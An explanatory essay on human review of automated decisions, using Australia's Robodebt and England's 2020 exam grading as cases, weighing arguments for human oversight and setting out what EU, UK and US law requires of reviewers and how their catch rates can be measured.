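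Australia's Robodebt scheme used arithmetic, not AI. It went through several versions, and BTW Media notes that staff were more involved in the later ones. In the version that began in 2016, a Royal Commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts", as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). By Christmas 2016 the department was sending out more than 20,000 debt notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. Staff had previously taken a year to raise that many, Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reported. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* put the number of victims at more than 500,000. The government reduced to zero every debt that was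 based on income averaging, according to a 2024 summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator.

In England, the pandemic forced the government to cancel the summer exams of 2020, and the regulator Ofqual had to find another way to award grades. Teachers sent in a predicted grade for every student and ranked the students in each subject. For classes of more than 15, Ofqual's model ignored the predicted grades. It worked out how many of each grade a school should get and handed them out in rank order. For A grades in chemistry, leaving out some adjustments, the calculation was:

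share of As = past share + (share expected from this year's students − share expected from past students)

The expected shares came from students' results in earlier exams. Suppose 10% of a school's past chemistry students got an A, and the expected shares were 14% for this year's students and 12% for past ones. The model added the two-point difference to the 10%, so 12% of this year's students could get an A, or three in a class of 25. The student the teacher ranked fourth got a B at best, however good she was. After four days of protest, the government let students have the teacher's grade wherever it was higher.

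### Five arguments and nine roles

| Argument | What it assumes | Must the reviewer be more accurate than the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| A person corrects errors | The reviewer can recognise some of the machine's mistakes, and she puts right more judgements than she spoils | Yes, on the cases she changes |
| A person treats the case as an individual one | Serious decisions should rest on someone's own circumstances, and the data leave some of these out | No, but she must consider something the machine did not |
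| Someone must answer for the decision | A machine can't take blame or make amends, and the reviewer controls the outcome | No |
| People have a right to a hearing and reasons | Only a person can really listen, and the reviewer can act on what she hears | No |
| A person notices that conditions have changed | The machine's rule suits past conditions, and the reviewer can alert someone who is able to change it | Only once conditions have changed |

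Lawmakers can have other reasons for keeping a human reviewer. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that a person may play in an automated decision. The corrective role covers the first two rows of the table, and the accountability and resilience roles match the third and the last. The paper splits the right to a hearing and reasons into a justificatory role (giving reasons) and a dignitary role (showing respect). In the other four roles, a person can slow a system down (friction), keep a job that would otherwise disappear (a "warm body"), connect the system to its users (an interface), or simply show that somebody has done something about the risk (a stand-in). Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people who review automated decisions today are stand-ins.

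They complain that lawmakers rarely specify which role a human reviewer should play. Unless the role is specified, nobody can tell whether a reviewer is doing well. A teacher who never changes a mark is useless as a corrector unless every mark is already correct, but she may be very good at explaining the marks to students.

### Correcting errors

A reviewer can improve on a machine that is more accurate than she is, as long as she chooses her overrides well. If e is the share of the machine's judgements that are wrong, c is the reviewer's catch rate and w is her wrongful override rate, review reduces the number of errors when:

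c × e > w × (1 − e)

If the machine gets 10% of marks wrong and a teacher catches 60% of those errors, her review reduces the number of wrong marks only if she spoils fewer than about 6.7% of the right ones. If the machine gets only 1% wrong, that limit falls to about 0.6%. So the more accurate the machine is, the surer she needs to be before she overrides it.

When an automated system is wrong often enough, almost any human review helps. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and then take money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no person was involved, compared with 44% when someone reviewed them. The agency didn't assign cases to reviewers at random, so review may not explain the whole difference. But when 93 of every 100 accusations are wrong, a reviewer who catches only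 a tenth of the errors corrects about nine and can wrongly overturn at most seven correct accusations. The obvious objection is that a state should switch off such a system.

Review would have helped in Robodebt too, if the reviewer had the right documents. The department employed compliance officers to investigate discrepancies and contact the people concerned. An officer who checked the payslips of the woman in the example would have seen that she earned nothing while claiming, but one who saw only the averaged figure would have had no reason to doubt it. Proper checks would also have made it harder to send so many notices. At an hour per case, checking 20,000 notices a week would have taken more than 500 full-time officers, so the department would have had to hire them or send far fewer.

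A reviewer would have had a harder time with the exam grades. Without an exam, nobody knew the right grade for the fourth chemistry student. If the reviewer gave her an A, the class would have four As instead of three, and if thousands of reviewers did the same, grades would rise across the country. Grades did rise when the government went back to teachers' grades, with the share of A-level entries given an A or A* going from about a quarter in 2019 to about 38%. The fault was in how the model divided grades between schools, and reviewers looking at one student at a time could not fix it.

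The classic objection to relying on people to correct a machine comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions, such as whether a prisoner on parole would reoffend, with those of a simple statistical rule. In nearly all of them the rule did at least as well. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) analysed 136 such comparisons and found the rules about 10% more accurate on average. Experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the rules kept their advantage even when the experts were experienced. If rules usually beat experts, an expert who overrides a rule may well make the prediction worse.

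The best reply is that a reviewer doesn't compete with the rule, because she sees its answer and can leave most cases alone. Meehl himself imagined a man who reliably goes to the cinema every week but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should override the prediction that he will go. Unfortunately, people tend to see broken legs everywhere. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reads the research up to then as showing that people's overrides typically do more harm than good. (A later section examines these experiments and newer ones.)

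Meehl's evidence also concerns rules that researchers had compared with real outcomes, so it does not support a rule like income averaging. In a preface that Tasmanian Times reprinted, the Royal Commissioner called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". The Australian Greens, a political party, say on their page *Robodebt* that averaging had already produced higher debts than manual checks in a 2014 pilot.

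### Treating the case as an individual one

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) defends human review on grounds of individual justice, the idea that each case deserves an assessment on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. He argues that only human judgement can provide this. His earlier paper *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) explains that a statistical model can't, because it gives the same answer to everyone with the same features, based on what happened to earlier people who shared them. Adding more features makes the groups smaller, but the model's answer still depends on which group a person belongs to. A human reviewer can consider a fact that nobody thought to record and reason about it in a way that nobody planned for.

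Sometimes the extra fact makes the judgement more accurate. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that doctors can give blood if needed. A doctor who knows that her patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions should adjust the estimate. But individual justice also covers facts that matter for reasons other than accuracy. A judge might shorten a sentence because the defendant is nursing a dying parent, even though doing so doesn't improve on the machine's prediction.

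The exam grades clearly violated individual justice. A student's grade depended on how other people at her school had done in previous years, and the model's only information about her own chemistry was her place in the ranking. A reviewer with her coursework and practice exams could have judged her own work. In Robodebt, individual attention mattered mostly because it would have produced the right sum. The law already set out how to calculate what each person was due, and the woman in the example needed someone to apply it to her actual earnings, not to use discretion.

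The argument has become a little weaker since Binns's 2019 paper. The models he discusses have a fixed set of inputs, whereas a language model can read a student's letter about her circumstances. His deeper point, that models generalise from past cases, probably still holds, but people generalise too. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes research by Dhami and Ayton, who accurately modelled UK bail decisions with simple decision trees that used only a few cues. If a court decides on so few facts, the defendant gets little individual justice, even from a human judge.

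People are also inconsistent. In 2018 Ofqual's researchers estimated that students had a 96% chance of receiving the grade senior examiners would have given them for a mathematics qualification, but only a 52% chance for one in English language and literature. A rule that imitates a person can be more accurate than that person simply because it applies the same reasoning every time. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed that rules fitted to clinicians' own diagnoses were more accurate than most of the clinicians.

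Binns himself also worries that human judgement may reach people unevenly. If head teachers reconsider grades only for students with persistent parents, then only those students, who already have an advantage, receive individual justice.

These are serious problems, but the fairness of a consistent rule depends on how it compares people. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* points out that the principle of treating like cases alike doesn't specify which similarities matter. The department consistently treated someone who earned $26,000 evenly over a year the same as someone who earned it all in six months, although the law based their benefits on what they earned each fortnight. Officers with payslips would have treated them more fairly, even if the officers' decisions were inconsistent.

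### Answering for the decision

If a machine wrongly accuses someone of fraud, punishing the machine is pointless, and it can't apologise or make amends. This is a reason to make a person answerable for the decision, even if she is no more accurate than the machine. But making her answerable works only if she could have decided otherwise. Crootof and colleagues think it can be legitimate to hold the reviewer responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision.

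Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the person nearest to an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in Elish's cases the human operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame. One case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water, so the operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. For weeks, managers had tolerated the clogged pipe that started the trouble, but headlines blamed human error.

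The same thing happens with automated judgements. Green describes how police in Detroit arrested an innocent Black man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

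If Robodebt had included reviewers, an officer who had to sign hundreds of notices a week could easily have been blamed for a method that senior officials and ministers had approved. In England, the question of blame arose at a higher level. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades, and the head of Ofqual resigned. A teacher reviewing the grades one by one could not fairly have been held responsible for how many As her school received.

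The best reply to Elish is to blame people in proportion to the control they had. Her cases show people bearing responsibility for things they couldn't prevent, which is a reason to give reviewers more power or less blame, but hardly a reason to hold nobody accountable. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly argues that the law should recognise what different arrangements can achieve and assign responsibility accordingly, because many failures are outside the reviewer's control. In Robodebt, an officer might answer for ignoring a payslip, and the department head for the averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended changing the law so that an inquiry into the conduct of agency heads could continue after they left office.

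### A hearing and reasons

Someone who faces a serious decision can reasonably expect to tell her side of the story and to learn why she lost. This expectation doesn't depend on accuracy, since a defendant is entitled to a trial even when the evidence against her is overwhelming. Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of the argument that human decision-makers show respect. In the strong version, they do so simply by being human, while in the weaker one they do so by doing something useful, such as listening or letting the person contest the decision. Crootof and colleagues find the weaker version more palatable. The strong version oddly implies that a clerk who approves a debt without reading the file has shown the debtor respect.

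Robodebt failed this test from the first letter. The University of Technology Sydney's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* notes that the letters gave no basis for the debts, so people could hardly tell whether theirs was wrong, let alone challenge it. If the official had asked the woman in the example when she started work, she could have settled the matter in one conversation.

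A hearing about the exam grades would have been less useful but perhaps more revealing. At first only schools could appeal, and only on narrow grounds such as wrong data. An honest reviewer would have had to tell the fourth chemistry student that the model gave her school three As and that her teacher had ranked three people above her. She could not have acted on that reason, because almost none of it was about her.

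A reviewer needs the power to change the decision as well as the willingness to listen. In an opinion piece about a newer Australian system, The New Daily (2026) complains that a reviewer who hears an appeal can only order another assessment, after which the system makes the decision again.

People may not notice whether a human review is careful, however. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people in two experiments to evaluate decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants rated an algorithm's decisions as less fair than a human judge's. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final word, even if she barely scrutinised it, though this effect was complete only among White and conservative participants and partial among others. An institution can therefore make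 its decisions look fair with very little human scrutiny, and a survey showing that defendants are satisfied is poor evidence that anyone has heard them.

The argument also doesn't require a person to check every case. A good hearing on request might be enough if people know how to ask for it and nobody collects the debt in the meantime.

### Noticing that conditions have changed

A rule suits the conditions its designers had in mind. When something unforeseen happens, a person may be able to stop the system or take over, which Crootof and colleagues call a resilience role. A reviewer might therefore be worth keeping even if she always does worse than the machine in normal conditions. Crootof (2019) argues in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* that courts face a related risk, because turning law and judges' reasoning into code could make it harder for the law to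 develop.

Everybody knew that conditions in 2020 were abnormal, but the model still predicted that each school would do about as well as in the past, after adjusting for its students' earlier results. A head teacher who had just rebuilt a weak chemistry department knew that this was wrong for her school. Schools saw the grades only a day before the students did, so she had no time to get them changed.

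In Robodebt, the rule was wrong from the start, so reviewers had to notice an existing flaw rather than a change, and they did. People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose independent members could set a debt aside. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, numerous tribunal decisions struck down the use of averaging, yet the scheme remained in place until 2019. These decisions were right, but the department kept sending notices to other people.

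The system could not learn from such rulings. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of the automation as a system of rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". Someone had to tell the people who could change the rules what the tribunal had decided. The Commission recommended publishing important first-level rulings, bringing them to the attention of senior officials, and giving frontline staff better ways to report problems.

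This is probably the most important lesson of Robodebt for human review. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) asks how a review of one person's case would lead to action on the whole system. Banks (2026) gives part of the answer in *Humans-around-the-loop*, arguing that good oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, its developers and the people it affects. A compliance officer who sees one strange debt may think it is a fluke. If she compares cases with ten colleagues, she may realise that the averaging is at fault, but the debts will stop only if she can persuade someone who controls the method.

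### Does human review make bad systems acceptable?

Green examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents from around the world that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that the evidence did not support these policies. He also argued that they do harm, because a promise of human review reassures the public and lets agencies adopt systems they should have rejected.

Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to deal with the tool's errors, and upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. If the score can't change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the court needed to ask whether the tool was good enough. He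 also argues that even excellent reviewers would not justify some systems, since a surveillance tool that violates people's rights would still violate them if it were more accurate.

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify it in a written report, which the public or an elected body must then approve, as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, does for surveillance technology. The agency must first show that the use doesn't cross a "red line", such as police facial recognition, which he would ban. It must then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, while the algorithm can do most of the deciding if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. Otherwise, people should stay in charge,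 and the algorithm may assist only if rigorous research shows that it helps. If the agency plans to rely on reviewers, it must test how people work with the algorithm, first in experiments with ordinary people and then with the professionals who will do the job.

This would have been a good defence against Robodebt, if officials had been honest. Working out a debt needs little discretion, but averaging income was unreliable, and simply comparing the results with payslips would have shown this. The defence's weakness is that the agency writes its own report. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging was unlawful, but the proposal to cabinet left this out. The Royal Commission therefore recommended attaching such advice to future proposals and having an independent body monitor and audit automated decisions. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government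 accepted the recommendations at least in principle, but The New Daily complained in April 2026 that nothing had changed.

Ofqual's experience raises more doubt about Green's argument. In April 2020 Ofqual held a public consultation on its approach, which drew more than 12,000 responses and broad support for most of the proposals. It also tested several models against earlier years' results. This process fell well short of what Green asks for, because the public could comment on the principles but didn't see the full model until results day. Still, it suggests that people may approve of an algorithm in general and reject it once they see how it affects them.

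The best reply to Green is that approving a system and reviewing its judgements solve different problems. He partly agrees, since he doesn't want governments simply to remove human oversight and would keep people in charge of decisions that need discretion. A public body could have rejected averaging for everyone at once, which the tribunal's members never managed to do case by case. But nobody could have known in April 2020 that the fourth student in a particular chemistry class would deserve an A, so someone would still have had to look at her work.

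## What does the law require of a human reviewer?

Two regulations contain most of the European Union's rules on human review. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions, and the AI Act will require the makers and users of high-risk systems to arrange human oversight. Together, they entitle reviewers to authority, training, information and a way to stop the system. But neither specifies how many of the system's errors a reviewer should catch, and the main British and American rules don't either.

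### When a machine may decide alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court (the CJEU), quotes the article in full. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of online credit and online recruitment without any human intervention. A final exam grade that decides a university place would probably have a significant enough effect, but a weekly spelling test grade probably wouldn't.

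Levitina (2024) explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that the article operates as a general prohibition, although it describes a right. A machine may decide alone only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

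So a school can lawfully either involve a teacher before the marks count, which keeps the marks outside the prohibition, or let the machine decide under one of the exceptions. Consent is a weak basis for an exception because a student who refuses may have no other way to get a grade, so the school would most likely need a national law that allows automated marking. The preamble also says that solely automated decisions "should not concern a child". It isn't binding by itself, but it makes automated marking harder for a school to defend.

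### What makes involvement "meaningful"?

In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities addressed what a teacher must do for her involvement to take the marks outside Article 22. As Levitina summarises them, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and she must consider information besides the machine's output. Someone who routinely applies the output without influencing the result doesn't count.

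A teacher who reads each script and can change the mark clearly passes this test, but one who sees only a column of numbers and clicks "approve" fails it, even if her name is on every result. A teacher who spends ten seconds on each script is a harder case. She has the authority, the competence and the script in front of her, but she can hardly be considering what the student wrote in that time.

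Levitina objects that the GDPR sets no quality requirements for the reviewer, who may be badly qualified, biased or too trusting. She also points out that if an organisation says a person was involved, it may conclude that Article 22 doesn't apply and that it therefore needn't tell anyone about the automation. A student who doesn't know that a machine marked her essay has no reason to ask how the teacher used the machine's mark.

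### When the score is itself the decision

The 2023 judgment concerned SCHUFA, a German company that predicts whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores. It refused to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

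The German court that referred the case saw a problem with this answer. If the lender alone made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give the woman the explanation that people can demand for automated decisions. The lender couldn't give her one either, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

The CJEU closed this gap. In the wording quoted by the law firm Michalsons, calculating a score is itself automated decision-making if another party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* highlights that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, which seems to be the fact that mattered most. The CJEU then sent the case back to the German court to decide whether national law provided an exception.

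Suppose a company sells a marking machine to an exam board, whose teachers approve nearly every mark it produces. By analogy with the ruling, the company may be taking an automated decision each time the machine produces a mark, and calling the mark a suggestion isn't enough to escape Article 22. The analogy is imperfect because the ruling was about contracts and an exam isn't one, but a supplier would be unwise to rely on that difference.

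It is hard to tell from the results alone whether teachers rely too heavily on a machine. If the machine gets 990 of 1,000 marks right, a perfect reviewer changes ten marks and a teacher who never opens a script changes none, so both follow the machine at least 99% of the time. To tell them apart, a court would need to know what each looked at, or what each did with the ten wrong marks.

The European Commission has proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a larger revision of EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In May 2026 the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, was still discussing a compromise text for the revision.

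### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act classifies systems by their intended use. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes" (quoted in Limante's 2026 slides on AI in education). The European Commission gives the example of a tool that analyses exams and proposes grades that count towards a final evaluation. Such a tool is therefore high-risk even if a teacher makes every decision. A program that only averages grades teachers have already given can fall under an exception for narrow procedural tasks, and one that looks for odd patterns in teachers' marking can fall under a separate exception.

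Article 14 is mainly addressed to the provider, the company that develops the system. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build safeguards into the product or specify measures for the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system. Paragraph 4 then lists what the people assigned to oversight must be in a position to do:

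| Clause | The overseer can | In the marking example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that it marks drawings badly, and would see a sudden run of zeros |
| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Her training covers automation bias |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "82%" is the student's score or the machine's confidence |
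| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can change a 9 to a 14, or mark a script by hand |
| (e) | Interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar, so that it halts safely | She can hold back all the results without losing the marks |

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a tool for marking a national exam would need more oversight than a tool for a small college course. Clause (d) gives the teacher a power, but Article 14 doesn't oblige her to use it on any particular script or require a person to look at each mark. An exam board could arguably comply by having one trained person watch the averages, with a stop button. It might still breach Article 22 of the GDPR, because nobody would have read most of the scripts.

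The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that picks out a face in a crowd. Under paragraph 5, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. In the Detroit case described earlier, such a rule would have required two people to confirm the match before the police acted on it. But lawmakers in the EU can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained, if they consider two checks disproportionate.

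### Is it enough to be aware of automation bias?

Clause (b) covers the tendency to over-rely on a machine, which Microsoft's 18 guidelines leave out. It requires only that overseers can remain aware of this tendency, and scholars disagree about how much this requirement achieves.

While the Act was still a draft, *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) tested the article against conditions in public services and criticised the draft for putting little emphasis on overseers' own responsibilities. In a 2025 paper on the clause, Laux and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier argued that it makes the provider responsible for awareness of the bias, although some of the causes lie in the workplace, which the deployer controls. They also questioned whether the law should regulate over-reliance itself instead of awareness of it.

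In the clause's defence, a law that covers exam marking, visa applications and medical devices can hardly prescribe one remedy for all of them. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, but they are late. Laux and Ruschemeier wanted those standards to draw on research into the bias. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), which drew on work with a bank's developers and compliance staff, still found that the Act offered providers limited operational guidance.

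The critics seem right about the wording of clause (b). A provider could plausibly satisfy it with a training video, whether or not teachers then read the scripts more carefully. Paragraph 1 is more promising because it requires that people can *effectively* oversee the system. If a trial showed that trained teachers missed nearly all of a machine's errors, its provider would struggle to argue that they could oversee it effectively. But Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to run such a trial.

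### What the deployer must do

Many of the conditions for good oversight are in the deployer's hands. As the law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) notes, the deployer decides who reviews, how much time they have and how it measures their productivity. The main duties in the European Commission's *Article 26* would affect a school as follows:

- It must use the machine according to the provider's instructions.
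- It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- It must monitor the machine. If it has reason to think that the machine presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.
- It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- It must tell students that it is using the system, even if the machine only assists with the decision.

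The last of these largely closes Levitina's loophole for high-risk systems, because the school must now tell students about the machine even if a teacher is involved. The logs could be just as useful if they record both the machine's mark and the final one. An inspector could then count the overrides, and a student with a complaint would have a better chance of finding out how her script was marked.

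"Necessary support" is the vaguest of these phrases. A school that gives one teacher 1,000 scripts to review in one afternoon has probably not supported her, but Article 26 sets no maximum workload and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources.

### When the high-risk duties apply

None of these high-risk duties applied in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as education, employment and credit, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them a few days before that. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one of the reasons. Its new dates are:

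| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for high-risk uses, including exam marking | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The Act will apply to systems already in use by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If a private college starts using a marking tool in 2026 and the design stays the same, Articles 14 and 26 may never apply to it. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A provider that replaces the language model inside its marking tool in 2028 may well have changed the design significantly, though people will probably disagree about what counts as significant.

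The Omnibus also softened the AI literacy duty, which already applied to all AI systems. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough to use AI sensibly, and now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. Until December 2027, therefore, a European school that uses a marking machine has to rely mainly on the GDPR to work out what its teachers must do.

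### Britain and the United States

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, which took effect in February 2026. They define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The government can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

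The main change narrows the general prohibition to significant decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Organisations may automate other significant decisions if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Review in Britain will therefore more often come after the decision and only for people who ask. Exam boards in England still can't let a machine mark alone, because Ofqual's rules forbid it.

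The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22. The closest rules for businesses are regulations from California's privacy regulator, which were approved in 2025 and give companies until 1 January 2027 to comply. They apply to significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing or education, when a machine replaces human decision-making. To show that the machine hasn't replaced a human, a company needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This standard is close to the European idea of meaningful involvement. The rules don't cover public schools, because they aren't businesses.

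Several states have stricter laws on health insurance. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. An insurer's software may not deny, delay or change care on those grounds. A Texas law passed in 2025 bars the firms that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity and exercise independent judgement.

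These laws are more specific than the EU's about who must review and what they must consider. The Texas and Arizona laws apply only to denials, so an insurer there can let a machine approve treatment by itself. That makes sense if the aim is to protect patients, since a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. The same rule would suit exam marks less well, because when places are limited, a mark that is too high for one student can keep another from getting a place.

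California also requires insurers to review their software's performance periodically to improve its accuracy. But an insurer could do this thoroughly without finding out whether its physicians ever notice a wrong recommendation.

### Must anyone prove that reviewers catch errors?

None of the rules above explicitly requires an organisation to measure its reviewers' catch rate or to reach a particular rate. But the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, so a school that relies on its teachers' involvement should be able to show that their involvement was meaningful. It could use training records, job descriptions and the time spent on each script, though a catch rate would be better evidence.

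In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says how to carry out or enforce the oversight required by the AI Act. She is largely right about how to carry it out, but she exaggerates about enforcement, because the Act requires member states to set penalties, which may include fines. Still, an inspector can easily check whether a school trained its teachers and kept its logs, but will find it much harder to show that the teachers' oversight was ineffective.

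The clearest official description of what to look for is the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which the supervisor published in May 2026 for the EU's own institutions. It covers the organisational measures one would expect, such as a maximum workload per shift and the authority to halt the system without fear of reprisal. It also includes several ways to find out whether oversight works:

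- Track the error detection rate and how often people override the system.
- Test periodically how well operators decide without the system.
- Insert simulated anomalies and record how accurately and quickly operators respond.
- Audit a sample of decisions, for instance 10%, including both favourable and unfavourable ones.

The third measure uses what researchers call seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases. Suppose a teacher reviews 1,000 marks and changes three. As DLA Piper observes, very few overrides can indicate either an excellent system or excessive reliance on it. If the school had secretly added 20 scripts with wrong marks and she corrected only nine of them, it would know that she was missing more than half. (It would have to keep those scripts away from real students' results, and the EDPS recommends such tests only where they don't harm anyone.)

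The checklist is for self-assessment, and the EDPS states that it isn't designed to formally assess compliance. It doesn't specify whether nine out of 20 is good enough. It does specify that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, an institution should not put it into use until it has dealt with the risks. This would arguably rule out a machine that gets 100 of 1,000 marks wrong, however good the teacher is, until the institution has dealt with those risks.

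## How can one measure whether review catches errors?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts compliance checklists with empirical tests, in which reviewers watch a system for a set time and researchers record whether they detect its errors and override them correctly. Tests take far more resources and need people trained in running experiments. Results from one workplace may not hold in another, and it is unclear how often to repeat a test after the supplier updates the system. Langer and colleagues suggest adding a test when a checklist gives no clear result. But even a clear checklist result can have little to do with whether teachers catch errors, so a school that relies on review for serious decisions has good reason to test it whatever the checklist shows.

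### Counting what review changes

Suppose a machine marks 1,000 scripts pass or fail and gets 95% of them right, and a teacher reviews every mark. Let a be the machine's accuracy, c the teacher's catch rate and w her wrongful override rate. If a is 0.95, c is 0.40 and w is 0.03, the scripts divide up like this:

| | Final mark right | Final mark wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right (950) | Kept: a(1 − w), or 921.5 scripts | Spoiled: aw, or 28.5 scripts |
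| Machine wrong (50) | Caught: (1 − a)c, or 20 scripts | Missed: (1 − a)(1 − c), or 30 scripts |

(The half scripts are averages over many batches.) The right final marks are the ones she kept and the ones she caught:

final accuracy = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

Without review, accuracy would simply be a. Subtracting a leaves (1 − a)c − aw, so review raises accuracy only if:

(1 − a)c > aw

This is the error-correction condition discussed above, with 1 − a in place of e. Here the teacher catches 40% of the 50 errors but spoils 3% of the 950 right marks. She therefore corrects 20 marks and spoils 28.5, and accuracy falls from 95% to 94.15%. Even a 3% rate of spoiling outweighs her corrections because right marks far outnumber errors. To break even, she would have to catch 57% of the errors or spoil no more than about 2.1% of the right marks.

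A catch rate is therefore hard to interpret without the wrongful override rate. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection problem, in which a caught error is a hit and a correct mark wrongly overridden is a false alarm. A teacher who becomes more suspicious will usually have more of both, even if she is no better at telling right marks from wrong ones. In the extreme case, a teacher who reverses 40% of the marks at random also has a catch rate of 40%, but final accuracy drops to 59%.

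Measuring only overall accuracy can also miss a fall in the catch rate. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that people with AI assistance corrected fewer of the machine's errors even when their overall accuracy rose.

### When some errors matter more

So far, a missed error and a spoiled mark have counted as equally bad. Suppose instead that a missed error costs k times as much as a spoiled mark. Without review the total cost is 50k, and with review it is 30k + 28.5. Review pays if 20k is more than 28.5, which means that k must be above about 1.43. In general:

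k > aw ÷ ((1 − a)c)

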